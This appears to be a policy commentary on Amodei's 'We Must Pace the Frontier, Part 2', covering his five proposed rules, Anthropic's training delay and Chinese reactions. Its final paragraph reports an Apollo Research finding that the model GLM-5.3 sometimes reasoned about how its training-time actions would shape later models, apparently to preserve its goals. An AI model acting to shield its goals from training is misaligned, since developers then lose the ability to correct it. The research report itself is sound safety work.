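*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* came out on 30 November, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In it Amodei gives the content that his September step on coordination lacked, in the form of five principles for American law:

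1. Companies assess a new frontier model's risks each time they start training it or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test the models.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
4. Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before they use a much stronger model to improve the next generation. An agency could lengthen the wait.
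5. Regulators can block the training or deployment of models that pass certain levels of capability if safety and security have not kept up.

The fifth principle is close to the rule in China's September framework that safeguards must match the risk. The framework does not specify what should happen when safeguards fall short, whereas Amodei does and would give the government the power to enforce it.

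He also announced that Anthropic had slowed down a little on its own. It had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 technical staff from building capabilities to safety and security. The delay could grow if the work is not good enough by January, according to *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable.

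These steps are small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. On his projections, even the 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These figures come from an uncertain forecasting model, but they fall far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, but now thinks he should have said 85 instead of 50.

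The Global Times pointed out on 18 September that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. The delay, even if small, weakens that criticism, because falling six weeks behind OpenAI could cost Anthropic a significant amount of money. A critic could reply that the company waited until it had its investors' cash, since 爱范儿 notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's record share sale.

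### Did he answer his Chinese critics?

He did not change his position on containment. He still offers Beijing no relief from export controls in return for slowing down, and the three bills would add more controls. He also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so the September aim has not changed. The wording is friendlier in one place, where the new summary names China as the country to coordinate with, while the September plan's third step referred to authoritarian states.

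He also responds to people who suspect him of regulatory capture. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted rules mainly for its own protection would ask for a federal law that blocked stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

Most of what Amodei says about China is addressed to Americans. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei tells readers who fear losing the race that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This answers Leavy and Trump, but for Xi it nearly confirms what the Global Times had alleged.

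Lifland wants America to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would turn to ways of slowing China down only if it seemed determined to race. This would address the complaint that Amodei's offer came with an embargo. But it would also give up some of America's lead before China had promised anything, a concession Trump has shown no sign of accepting.

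### A quieter Chinese reaction

The first Global Times commentary appeared in September, less than twenty hours after the essay. The Global Times and China Daily do not seem to have published a comparable attack on the sequel in its first few days. Chinese commercial sites covered the sequel promptly and without hostility. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* ("Anthropic puts the brakes on AI of its own accord", 2026) summarised the delay and the proposed law from an American report. It included the criticism that the waiting periods are too short, but did not mention export controls. OpenAI's leaders had called for common safety standards on the same day, and 爱范儿 joked in its headline that ChatGPT, too, was now urging everyone to stop the "involution". The Global Times had used that word in September to introduce an accusation.

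The quieter response may mean only that Beijing is less interested in a proposal for American legislation than in a demand for an embargo. The second essay also appeared eleven days after a summit that both governments wanted to look successful. A few days of quiet don't establish a change of position, and the newspapers could repeat their September arguments if Congress passes the chip bills with Amodei's support.

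On 6 November, 新浪网's *CEO呼吁放缓AI发展，Anthropic模型能力却加速提升至此前约两倍* (2026), which drew on a Xinhua report, contrasted the Anthropic CEO's call for a slowdown with METR's report that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. 凤凰网科技 reported that most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, and that the company had redacted much of the evidence METR considered important, calling it commercially sensitive.

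### Chinese models kept coming

Chinese developers did not visibly slow down either. DeepSeek had released V4.1-Flash by 13 September, according to Zhang, but must have finished it before Amodei published anything. By mid-October Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, was studying GLM-5.3, the successor to the Chinese model that Hugging Face had used to analyse the July break-in. By 1 December Moonshot had followed Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro. The Rundown AI reported that K3.1 Pro beat Ergo, Amazon's new open-weight model, on two coding tests.

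These releases show that work continued, but they show little about its speed. The version numbers suggest improvements to existing models, and companies decide on such work months ahead. The releases also cannot show whether the American rule is working, because it had been in force for less than two weeks when December began. If the rule works, the first sign will probably be a late successor to Kimi K3 some time in 2027.

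In September, Chinese developers were dismissing loss of control as an American problem. Apollo later reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would affect later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.
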